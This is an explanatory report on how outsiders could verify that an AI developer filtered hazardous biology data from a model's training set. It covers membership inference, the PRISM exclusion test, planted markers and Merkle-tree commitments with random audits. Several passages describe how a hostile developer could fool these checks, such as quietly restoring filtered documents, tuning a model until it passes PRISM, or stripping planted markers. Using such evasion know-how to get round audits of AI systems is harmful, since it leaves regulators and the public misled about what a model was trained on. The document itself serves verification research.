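# Proving which data an AI model was trained on, and that a hazardous-data filter was applied

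## What would a proof of data filtering have to show?

Training-data filtering means removing chosen documents from a language model's training data before training begins. Developers have long done this to remove spam and duplicates. Some now also do it for safety, on the theory that a model trained without text on how to make a virus spread more easily will be less useful to someone who wants to do that. A proof of data filtering would let an outsider check that the developer removed the documents and trained the finished model only on what remained, without taking the developer's word for it. Work on such proofs draws on cryptography, machine learning and the verification of arms-control treaties.

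Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) to the public, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Nobody can recall weights after they are released, even if the filtering claim turns out to be false.

### One filter, step by step

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter to remove what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is biology that is not dangerous in itself but stands in for knowledge that is. Before filtering, their corpus held 409,935,485 English web documents for the main phase of training. A shorter final phase, called annealing, used another 89,061,637 documents, including academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked instructions.

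In the first stage, a simple program checks every document against a list of terms. To build the list, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, go through 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as proxy material and extract scientific terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text. The model then reviewed its own list, and a frequency test dropped terms that were too common in harmless biology papers. The remaining 6,178 terms range from the specific, such as "phlebovirus", to the broad, such as "bioinformatics". A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further review, which is the case for about 92% of the main corpus.

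Documents with two or more terms go on to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell proxy material from everything else. The model can process only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at once, so the program splits long documents into chunks and scores each one. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the program removes the whole document. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

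O'Brien and colleagues trained several models using variants of this two-stage filter. For their main "weak filter" model, they applied both stages only to the annealing data. For the main training phase, they used the word list alone and removed everything it flagged. They also released a separate model that used both stages throughout training, which is the easiest to reason about.

Even a careful description leaves a filter partly undefined. The paper by O'Brien and colleagues gives the rule as "two or more" terms almost everywhere, but as "more than two" in one sentence, and the two readings treat a document with exactly two terms differently. The threshold matters more. The two-stage filter removed 4.96% of the annealing documents at a threshold of 0.0105, but 2.02% at 0.5. "We used a word list and a ModernBERT classifier" would be true of both. So the declared filter, which the developer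 is held to, must be the exact program, word list, classifier and threshold. Anyone can check which reading of the paper is right because the code is published, but a one-sentence description in a company's safety report would not allow that check.

### The five links

The developer (called the "prover" in technical papers) trains the model and claims to have filtered its training data. The verifier checks that claim, and may be an auditor, a regulator, a customer or another state. The statement "we filtered our training data" contains five claims, and any of them can be false while the other four are true.

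1. *The raw corpus is fixed.* Suppose the filter ran on everything the developer had that month, and the model learned only from what came out. But nobody recorded what "everything" was. A year later the verifier asks for the corpus and the developer hands over a tidier one. Every check from then on concerns documents the model never saw.

2. *The declared filter ran on all of it.* The corpus sits in several thousand files. The classifier job crashed on forty of them, and the script copied those forty across unscored. Or the job ran perfectly, with the threshold at 0.5.

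3. *Training used only the output.* The filtered corpus, meaning what the filter let through, is exactly what it should be. Then a different team, putting together the annealing mixture, adds a few million academic papers that never went near the filter. Anything the model learned from that the developer did not report is undeclared data, whether or not someone meant to hide it.

4. *The model in use came from that training.* O'Brien and colleagues released well over a dozen models of identical size and architecture, one of them trained on the unfiltered corpus. Someone who loads the wrong file gets a model that looks the same from outside. A developer could also filter impeccably and then train the result further on virology papers before putting it into service.

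5. *The filter removes what it should.* Everything happened as declared, and the filter was a poor one. The expert-labelled examples behind the Deep Ignorance classifier were nearly all scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that it would miss the same knowledge in a lecture transcript or an exam question. They added rewritten versions of the papers to guard against that.

A complete and accurate log would settle only the first four, which are about what happened. The fifth depends on biology and on how models learn. A developer could have flawless evidence for the first four even if the filter had removed only harmless data.

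### Why the claim is hard to prove

A filtering claim is hard to prove mainly because it is negative. A developer can show that a document was in the training data by producing it and pointing to the step at which the model saw it, but showing that nothing else went in requires accounting for every step. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, treats this "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" as one of the basic challenges of the field. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system for logging training runs that has separate queries for whether a sample went into training and whether it stayed out. Even the second query requires a specific sample, while a filtering claim also covers hazardous documents that nobody has thought to list.

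Training corpora are also too large for people to check by reading. The Deep Ignorance corpus has about 499 million documents, and one person reading a document a minute, day and night, would need some 950 years. Frontier developers may have billions of documents. A computer can reread a corpus quickly enough, but that does not show that the model learned from it. Repeating the whole training run would come closer, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) rules that out as a routine check because a government would have to spend as much on computing for audits as all the developers put together.

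An affordable check therefore looks at a small part of the run, and Choi and colleagues are frank about the price. Such a check will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the true one in only a few data points, so they concentrate on catching large deviations. That is awkward for hazardous material in particular. Imagine a developer who puts back one in every thousand of the annealing documents that the filter took out. That makes about 4,400 documents, or 0.005% of the mixture, and they could be the worst 4,400. (Whether so few would teach a model much is a separate, empirical question.)

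The developer also holds all the evidence: the corpus, the filter's logs, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in a model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a published model, so readers have to take it at face value. California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such summaries don't show the practices behind a dataset. The developer also writes these summaries, so a verifier who uses them is still relying on the developer's word.

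Handing over all the data would also be difficult. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, says in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that private companies keep their pretraining details secret for competitive reasons and for fear of copyright suits. EleutherAI could be open about its study partly because it had neither concern. The documents the filter removed pose a separate risk, because together they form a sorted reading list for anyone who wants to build a weapon.

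### Three developers to guard against

How strong the proof has to be depends on whom the verifier is worried about.

A careless developer intends to report its training data accurately but makes mistakes. For example, a job might crash halfway through, or someone might point the training script at last month's data folder. Decent records and some random checks will catch many of these errors because nobody is trying to hide them.

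A second developer would cheat, but only if the odds of getting caught were low. Cryptographers call this a "covert adversary", and Choi and colleagues design their tests with it in mind. A check can deter such a developer without catching every false record, as long as exposure would harm the developer. If an audit has one chance in three of exposing a false record, a company with a reputation and large contracts to lose may well file a true one. *Verification for International AI Governance* counts deterrence among the purposes of verification, alongside catching violations and letting those who comply show that they do.

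A determined developer with a state's resources will do whatever a forgery requires, which might mean secretly running a second training run, hiring staff to fabricate the logs, or using a laboratory that can open up a chip. Earlier "proof of learning" schemes, which aim to show who did the work of training a model, had to withstand only cheats who use less computing power than the original run. Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard for a proof of training data, which must withstand every computationally feasible attack. Liu and Sharma likewise assume a malicious trainer who controls the training script, data, memory and storage but cannot break standard cryptography. To make their system fast, they also assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter a small scrambled program that takes the measurements. That assumption seems reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, one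 of the uses they have in mind, but it looks unsafe against an intelligence service.

### Six terms from cryptography

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a standard function computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so 64 characters can identify an entire corpus, and moving one comma in one document would change the hash.

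A *commitment* is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it. Say a developer wants to commit to the threshold 0.0105 and keep it private for now. Publishing its bare hash would be a mistake, since anyone could hash all ten thousand four-digit decimals between 0 and 1 and see which one matches. So the developer joins a long random string to the number, hashes the two together and publishes the result. When the time comes, the developer reveals the number and the string, and the verifier recomputes the hash. Nobody could have guessed the threshold beforehand, and the developer cannot now pretend that it was 0.5. (A Merkle tree extends the idea to a whole collection, so that the developer can open one document at a time.)

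A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An auditor who receives that commitment on 1 March might sign the hash together with the date. If the developer later changes the date to 1 January, the check fails. However, signature schemes can become forgeable over time. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported on 3 December that the US government and eight large companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Someone who can forge an old kind of signature can also backdate one, so a filtering record that has to last as long as the model may need to be signed again under a newer scheme.

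A test has *completeness* if it accepts true claims, and *soundness* if it rejects false ones except with a small probability that can be stated in advance. Suppose a man says he can tell two brands of cola apart by taste. A friend pours one of them at random, out of his sight, and he names it. They do this ten times, and he passes if he names all ten correctly. If he can tell them apart, he always passes, so the test is complete. If he can't and has to guess, he passes with probability 1 in 1,024, so the test is sound with that chance of error.

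Choi and colleagues define a proof of training data as one where the verifier accepts an honest developer's record with probability at least $1-\delta_1$ and rejects any record that names the wrong dataset with probability at least $1-\delta_2$, where both deltas are far below one half. They cannot set $\delta_1$ to zero, because hardware noise means that two runs of the same training never end on exactly the same weights. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some differences, which a dishonest developer can try to exploit. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their own tools are heuristics and do not yet meet the definition. Liu and Sharma state theorems that an honest training log passes their check with probability 1, and that a dishonest log's chance of passing has an upper bound that depends on the number of invalid training steps and the check's settings.

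A proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The cola test is roughly zero-knowledge because the friend poured the drinks and already knew every answer, so she learns only that the taster can tell the drinks apart. In data filtering, a developer might prove that a particular document in the committed corpus contains fewer than two terms from a committed word list, without showing the verifier either the document or the list.

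### What frontier developers have published

An attestation is signed evidence that a stated computation ran on stated inputs. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer seems to have published one for a filtering claim. Developers have described their filtering only in prose, and for a while they wrote little about it. In 2025, EleutherAI wrote that some model providers reported filtering for safety but that none described the method or the amount of data removed.

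Anthropic has since given a fuller account. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain how they scored documents with a classifier for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold, and trained models from scratch on the rest. They give the threshold they settled on, 0.939. But an outsider has no copy of the classifier or the corpus, and no commitment to either, and so cannot check any of the five links. The post describes experiments, and does not say that any released Claude model had its data filtered this way.

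Working attestations of training exist at a smaller scale. The Future of Life Institute has described a proof of concept in which security chips bind the inputs of a fine-tuning run to its outputs. Liu and Sharma tested their log on models with up to about 2 billion parameters.

The nearest work from a frontier developer is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic presents in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It lets a provider commit to a model's weights and then prove that a given reply came from them. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta, using roughly 72 times the usual amount of computing per processor. This would cover half of the fourth link, because a user could confirm which weights produced a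 reply. The proof does not cover how those weights were trained or which documents were used.

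## Can outsiders tell from the finished model that documents were left out?

An outsider without the developer's records can still test the model itself. Training adjusts the weights to make the training text more predictable, so each document may leave a small trace. Membership inference is the statistical search for that trace. If it worked, it would be well suited to checking a filtering claim, because a developer could not fool the test by removing documents from the corpus after training. The verifier needs only copies of the documents that should be missing and access to the probabilities the model gives each token.

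### How membership inference works

Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a document $x$ of $n$ tokens measures how poorly it predicted the tokens that did come next:

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training lowers a model's loss on its training documents, so the simplest test flags a document as training data if its loss falls below some threshold. This works badly because some text is easy for any model to predict. A model can have a lower loss on a boilerplate press release it was not trained on than on a dense virology paper it was trained on.

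Reference models correct for this. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, collected twice as many web documents as one model needed and trained each reference model on a random half. About half the reference models had therefore seen any given document. This produces two spreads of loss for the document, "in" and "out", and the test asks which of them the loss of the model under test fits better:

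$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell(x)\mid \text{in})}{p(\ell(x)\mid \text{out})}$$

Suppose the loss on one paper averages 2.90 in the reference models that trained on it and 3.00 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. The model under test has a loss of 2.92. If losses follow a bell curve, that value is about 3.3 times as likely from a model that trained on the paper as from one that didn't. This is some evidence that the model trained on the paper, but not enough to conclude that it did.

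The verifier then has to choose how high the ratio must be before the test flags a document. The true-positive rate is the share of members (documents in the training data) that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Researchers often report a single figure, the AUC, which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

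A membership test can have a respectable AUC and still be useless for detecting a small number of restored documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured a test with an AUC of 0.767 that caught 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose the developer imagined earlier puts back about 4,400 of the 4.4 million annealing documents that the Deep Ignorance filter removed. Run on all 4.4 million, such a test would correctly flag about 170 documents and wrongly flag about 44,000. If the developer had put none back, the test would still flag about 44,000, give or take a couple of hundred by chance. Restoring the documents would raise the total by only about 120, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) makes the same point about likelihood-ratio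 tests in general. Far fewer of the documents they flag turn out to be members when members are rare and the model has not overfitted.

### What it means when the test finds nothing

A filtering claim is a claim that certain documents were absent from the training data. A test may find no sign of them either because they were absent or because the test is too weak to detect them.

Suppose a test flags 20% of the documents a model was trained on, with a threshold strict enough that false alarms are negligible. The verifier runs it on 20 documents that the filter should have removed, and it flags none. If the developer had trained on all 20, the probability of this result would be $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, so the verifier can reasonably conclude that the developer did not train on the whole batch. But if the developer had trained on two of the 20, the test would still flag none 64% of the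 time. A verifier who began at even odds that a particular document was in the training data should now put the chance at 44%.

Checking more documents helps only up to a point. If the developer put back 1% of what the filter removed, each document checked has a 0.2% chance of raising an alarm, and the verifier must check about 1,500 for a 95% chance of at least one alarm. If the developer put back only 0.1%, the verifier must check about 15,000. With that many documents, even one false alarm per 10,000 would make an alarm unreliable evidence that the developer put anything back.

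The 20% is also an average over sources with very different detection rates. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, their test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers from arXiv. A biology filter mostly concerns scientific papers, so a verifier who calibrated the test on a general mix of documents would overestimate how well it detects them.

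### How well the tests have done

Early results looked much better than these. Researchers often used text written before a model's data cutoff as members and text written after it as non-members. But the content of a text, such as a mention of events in 2023, can reveal its date without any help from the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes how two studies exposed this flaw in 2024. Das and colleagues showed that a classifier could get a high AUC on such date-split sets without querying the model. Duan and colleagues took members and non-members from the same collection, tested Pythia models (an open family with public training data) of up to 12 billion parameters, and found results barely above chance.

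That left open whether the tests were poor or the documents had left only a faint trace. To find out, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They used 128 reference models per attack, which no verifier could afford for a frontier model. When each model trained once on an amount of text suited to its size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend by size. Ten passes over the same text raised it to 0.797 for one model. Results for single documents were unstable. For many documents, the attack had close to an even chance of flagging them correctly, and changing the random order of the training data could reverse the result.

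In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the models, has published all their training data. The researchers matched members and non-members on quality, date and vocabulary wherever they could, and confirmed that a classifier using the words alone did no better than chance. The best attack reached an average AUC of 0.68, and the best on data from the main phase of training reached 0.61. Academic papers were among the hardest material, with an average of 0.52 across attacks, while curated mathematics problems were much easier. Without the matching, AUCs rose by as much as 0.42 or fell by as much as 0.31, depending on the attack and the source, so a flawed comparison can hide a real signal as well as exaggerate one.

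Repetition makes text easier to detect, but it can also make the source harder to identify. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used exact counts of how often individual sentences appeared in two public corpora. A loss test did not do very well on sentences with one to 1,000 copies, and the number of copies within that range made little difference. It did much better on famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies. However, famous lines are common in both corpora, so a low loss on one of them could reflect its fame rather than exposure to a particular corpus.

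The cleanest measurement comes from Banaei and colleagues, who re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of the main training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with some documents swapped in. They had matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into training. The institute's released run used the same data in the same order apart from the swaps, so it shows how the model would have turned out without them. That makes it a nearly ideal reference model, which no real verifier would have.

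A single exposure did leave a trace. In 85.4% of pairs of documents new to the model, the inserted one gained more predictability than its partner. But the gain varied so much between documents that the test caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.566. Inserting eight copies of a paper raised the detection rate to 79%, though the sample was small. The later training that turns the model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place, so a developer could not count on it to erase the evidence. Changing the format weakened the effect more. Banaei and colleagues found only about 35% of it when they inserted papers as LaTeX source and tested with text taken from the PDFs.

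### Pooling many documents

Weak evidence about single documents can add up to stronger evidence about a collection. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) combined several membership scores for each document, then tested whether the average for a suspect collection differed from the average for a held-out collection, which the model had never seen. With 1,000 documents, the method distinguished training data from held-out data for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and it gave no false positives when they compared two held-out collections.

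The arithmetic is simple. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations. Averaging over $n$ pairs shrinks the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the difference becomes $0.71\sqrt{n}$ standard errors. With 13 pairs that is about 2.6, comfortably past the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level, and the test succeeds about four times in five. If the only available reference was the checkpoint from which the final stage began, the number rose to 87 pairs. (Checkpoints have other uses in an audit, which come later.)

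This looks promising for filtering, since a verifier mostly wants to know about hazardous documents as a class, but a suitable comparison set is hard to choose. Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on some arXiv papers also made unseen arXiv papers more predictable to it. This spillover was larger than the effect of training on a paper itself. When they compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

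An honest developer who removes hazardous virology but keeps ordinary biology would face the same risk. To avoid a false accusation, the verifier needs documents that were certainly never in the corpus and that match the removed ones in hazard, subject and style. Few such documents exist, and collecting them is unwise. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, a 2026 audit of such tests, found that just over 60% of outcomes were correct. It also identified the need for a truly comparable unseen set as a main weakness of dataset inference.

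A significant result from dataset inference is evidence that the developer used the collection, but an insignificant result doesn't show that the developer left it out.

### PRISM, a test for exclusion

*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, a test that can provide positive evidence that a model did not train on a dataset. It relies on the observation that two language models that have never seen a set of documents tend to rank them similarly by difficulty. Training a model on the documents changes its ranking, because the hard ones become easier. On a set of Wikipedia pages, the correlation between two Pythia models' rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.25 after one of them had trained on the pages.

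To turn this into a test, the verifier first picks an open reference model that was certainly not trained on the dataset, for example because it predates the documents. The verifier then trains a copy of this model on the dataset while also training it to imitate the output probabilities of the model under test. This "distilled reference" stands in for a version of the tested model that was trained on the dataset.

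All three models then score every document. The score, called Min-K%++, looks at the tokens that the model found most surprising and measures how surprising they were relative to the alternatives at that point in the text. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two models' scores, and $R$, $D$ and $T$ are the reference, the distilled reference and the tested model, the test statistic is

$$\Delta = \rho(R,T) - \rho(D,T)$$

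A positive $\Delta$ means the tested model ranks the documents more like the model that was not trained on them. The verifier recalculates $\Delta$ on 10,000 random resamples of the documents. If $\Delta$ is zero or negative in fewer than 5% of the resamples, PRISM counts the dataset as excluded.

The verifier can run the test without the model's weights, but needs the probability the model assigns to every token in the vocabulary at every position, which only some commercial services provide. A few hundred documents are enough, but the verifier must have copies of them and train a model on them, which is a problem when they are hazardous documents that a biosecurity filter removed.

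In the main experiment, PRISM correctly cleared four Pythia models on all eight datasets. Shetty and colleagues then trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on another 6 billion tokens, with parts of those datasets mixed in, and PRISM did not wrongly clear it on any of those parts. PRISM correctly cleared the same model on the held-out parts of seven datasets, but the result for PubMed, the biomedical set, was inconclusive.

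Those results depend on the reference model. The table gives the p-values for the 410-million-parameter model on four datasets it was trained on. Any value below 0.05 means the test wrongly cleared the model of training on that dataset.

| Size of reference model | PubMed | Hacker News | arXiv | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.858 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 160 million | 0.461 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |
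| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.354 | 0.113 | 0.302 |

With the two smaller references, both smaller than the model under test, PRISM wrongly cleared the model of having seen data in six of eight cases. An open reference for a frontier model would probably also be smaller than the model being tested. Shetty and colleagues also had to choose how strongly the distilled reference should imitate the tested model, and weaker settings risked wrong clearances. They chose the setting using models whose training history they knew, which a verifier would not know for the model being tested.

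A deeper worry is that PRISM counts a missing trace as evidence that the documents were left out. If a very large training run changes the ranking of a few thousand documents too little to detect, a model trained on them will look the same as one that was not. Shetty and colleagues tested exposure during a short additional run and acknowledge that longer training may change the results. In the OLMo 2 benchmark, Min-K%++ reached an AUC of only 0.51 on data from the main phase of training. PRISM uses the score differently, so this result does not directly refute the method, but it suggests that the trace may often be too faint to detect.

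A hostile developer could cheat PRISM in several ways. PRISM assumes that the developer used either the whole dataset or none of it, so a developer could train on a tenth of the documents, or on rewritten versions. Because the reference model has to be public, the developer could also run the test in private and keep adjusting the model until it passed. Or it could return altered probabilities, unless the verifier had the weights or a proof of inference. Tying the tested model to the one in service is a separate problem. Shetty and colleagues did not test any of these attacks. However, *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed for other membership tests that changing a single training document can be enough to hide a member, and that accuracy trades off against resistance to such tampering.

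### Can a membership test ever be proof?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests would not solve the problem. In their example, a publisher who accuses a developer of using an article must show that the test would rarely flag the article if the developer had left it out. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model many times on the same data without the article. An outsider has neither the data nor the money to do this, and cannot estimate the rate from the one existing model.

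The usual substitutes do not measure the right thing. Later articles differ from the tested ones in date and topic. An author could instead compare the published text with unpublished drafts, but once a text is published, other people write about it online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it would have been trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about the books. Similarly, a developer could remove a famous virology paper but keep the news stories about it, and the model would still seem to have been trained on the paper.

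That argument concerns accusations that a model was trained on a particular document. To check a filtering claim, a verifier instead needs to know how often the test would miss a document that the model did see. This rate is also a probability over training runs, which an outsider cannot repeat, so the objection seems to apply equally.

Banaei and colleagues were able to measure both error rates only because OLMo 2 comes with its data, its training order and a released run to compare against. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical method that does not require retraining. It returns a list of suspected training documents and limits the expected share of wrong entries, but it does not give certainty about any one document. Each candidate gets a p-value from its rank among documents known not to be in the training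 data. If there are 999 such documents and the candidate looks more like training data than all of them, its p-value is 0.001. A standard correction for multiple tests then determines how many candidates go on the list. With the limit set at 5%, the measured share of wrong entries was 4.94% for one Pythia model.

The guarantee holds only if the known non-members resemble the non-members among the candidates. Zhang and colleagues challenge this assumption, and one of the main benchmarks in the paper that presents the method separates the two groups by date. A more basic problem for filtering is that the method limits false positives but not missed members, so even an empty list would satisfy the guarantee. In tests on a 20-billion-parameter model with the limit at 10%, the method found between 1.7% and 5.9% of the members, depending on the score.

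### Planted markers

Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of evidence, including long verbatim passages that the model reproduces, and markers that someone planted in advance. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. Later the publisher computes the model's loss on that number and on all the numbers it might have drawn instead, and ranks them. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is no different from the rest. With $|\mathcal{X}|$ possible numbers, the chance that it lands among the $k$ lowest losses is

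$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

Flagging a marker only when it ranks in the lowest 1% gives a false-positive rate of at most 1% and requires no retraining. The bound holds only if the publisher chose the marker at random and it did not spread to other pages, which is why a meaningless string works better than a memorable phrase.

A verifier might be able to use markers to test a filter. The necessary techniques exist, but no published study seems to have tried them on a safety filter. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an auditor who opens ordinary accounts with an AI provider, uploads documents containing markers, and checks whether the provider trained on them. To test a filter, the verifier could publish ordinary pages that the declared filter should keep and biology pages that it should remove, with a different random marker on each page, before the developer collects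 its data. The biology pages need not be dangerous, but they would have to score above the filter's threshold.

The ordinary pages would show how sensitive the test is on this particular model, which the other tests don't measure. Suppose each group has 300 pages, and 90 of the ordinary markers rank in the lowest 1%, where chance alone would put three. If only three of the biology markers rank that low, the verifier has good evidence that the filter removed most of the biology pages. If the filter had let through even a tenth of them, about 12 biology markers should have ranked that low. If only about three ordinary markers rank that low too, the verifier knows that the test was too weak and draws no conclusion.

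The markers might well leave no trace. Developers strip hidden text from web pages and remove duplicates, and the OLMo 2 experiment suggests that detecting a document reliably requires several copies in the training data. A hostile developer could also search for odd strings, delete them and keep the biology text. Markers in the wording itself would be harder to remove. *LexiMark* (2025) hides them in word substitutions, and *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 even after the whole document has been paraphrased. But the simple bound on false positives applies only if the verifier chose the marker at random from a known set.

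Even a perfect marker tests only the route by which it reached the developer. The 300 planted biology pages could show that the filter ran on documents from the open web, but they would not reveal that a developer had put back one in a thousand of the removed pages. They also would not reveal that a developer had bought a journal archive and added it to the annealing data unfiltered, because the archive would contain none of the planted pages.

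## What can be shown by committing to the corpus in advance and checking random samples?

A verifier can learn more than it could from the finished model alone if the developer cooperates before training begins. The developer publishes a commitment that fixes the corpus, and the verifier later opens a random sample of the corpus and reruns the filter on that sample. This addresses the first two links, namely that the raw corpus is fixed and that the declared filter ran on all of it.

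### Merkle trees

A developer can commit to a corpus with a Merkle tree, then show that a particular document was in it without handing over the rest. If the developer instead hashed the corpus as one file, the verifier would need the whole file to recompute the hash.

Suppose a developer has eight documents, $D_1$ to $D_8$. The developer hashes each one to get eight "leaves", $h_1$ to $h_8$, then joins neighbouring leaves and hashes each pair to get four hashes, the first of which is $h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2)$. Hashing those in pairs gives two more, $h_{1234}$ and $h_{5678}$, and hashing these together gives the Merkle root. The root is 32 bytes long if the developer uses SHA-256, and a change to any of the eight documents would change it.

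To prove that $D_3$ is in the tree, the developer hands over $D_3$ and three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The verifier hashes $D_3$ to get $h_3$ and works upwards:

$$h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \quad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \| h_{34}), \quad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \| h_{5678})$$

If the result matches the published root, $D_3$ was in the collection when the developer published the root. The verifier has seen none of the other seven documents.

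Doubling the corpus adds only one hash to the proof that a document is in it. A billion is just under $2^{30}$, so the proof for a corpus of a billion documents takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes such trees as a record of training runs. It also requires the developer to sign the root, so that nobody can replace it unnoticed.

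### Proving that a document is absent

In an unsorted tree, the developer could prove a document's absence only by opening every leaf. Sorting the leaves by hash makes this take much less work. Suppose the eight hashes, in order, begin 0a, 1f, 3c, 58, 7e, 9b, c2 and f0, and the verifier asks about a paper whose hash begins 64, which would belong between 58 and 7e. The developer gives a proof of presence for each of those two leaves. The proofs show that they are the fourth and fifth leaves in the tree, so no leaf lies between them. For a billion documents, the two proofs together take under two kilobytes.

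This works only if the leaves are in order. A developer who had put the paper at the end, after f0, could give the same proof. The verifier can rule that out by reading the whole list of leaf hashes once, which is 32 gigabytes for a billion documents.

A bigger weakness is that a hash identifies one exact string of characters. Nik Khah, who counted copies of sentences in public corpora, notes that an exact search misses a sentence reprinted with a curly quote or a line break in a different place. Matching whole documents is even more fragile, because the same virology paper downloaded from another website, with a different footer, has an unrelated hash. So does a paraphrase. Removing punctuation and capitalization before hashing would catch some trivial variants but no paraphrases. A proof of absence is therefore useful in a dispute about one particular file, but it is little evidence about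 hazardous documents as a class. To check for those, the verifier has to run the filter on what the corpus does contain.

### Salts and dates

Someone could guess the document behind a plain leaf such as $h_4$ as easily as the threshold behind a bare hash, so the developer adds a different random string, called a salt, to each document before hashing it.

But salting breaks the proof of absence, because the verifier can no longer work out where a missing document would have been in the tree. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* proposes fixing this with a verifiable random function. Its outputs look random and only the holder of a secret key can compute them, but the key holder can prove that each output is correct. The developer uses the output for each document as its position in the tree. When the verifier asks about a document, the developer proves which position it would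 occupy and shows that the position is empty. In a test with existing software, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. At that rate, committing to the 499 million documents of the Deep Ignorance corpus would take about eight minutes.

The root has to be on record before the first training step, because a developer could otherwise prepare a cleaner corpus after training and commit to that instead. The developer could record it in a transparency log, a public list that people can add entries to but that nobody can remove entries from unnoticed. The 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued security certificates for websites, led to a log of this kind for certificates.

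A dated log entry shows that the corpus existed by that date, but the verifier still needs separate evidence of when training began. A developer could also easily log roots for twenty differently filtered corpora and later produce whichever one was most convenient. To prevent this, each entry should name the training run it belongs to, and the verifier should treat a run with more than one entry as if it had none.

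Choi and colleagues offer a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's clock. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes to a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order in which training goes through the data. Changing a single bit of one document produces a different seed and an unrelated order, so the developer has to settle on the corpus before starting. (Checking that training really followed the order requires saved checkpoints.)

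### The audit

An audit built on these commitments could run as follows.

1. The developer logs the root of the raw corpus, the root of the filtered corpus, the number of documents in each, and a commitment to the declared filter.
2. A lottery picks random positions in both trees.
3. The developer opens each chosen position by handing over the document, its salt and its path of hashes, and the verifier recomputes the root.
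4. The verifier runs the declared filter on each document from the raw corpus. If the filter keeps the document, the developer must prove that it is present in the filtered corpus. If the filter removes it, the developer must prove that it is absent.
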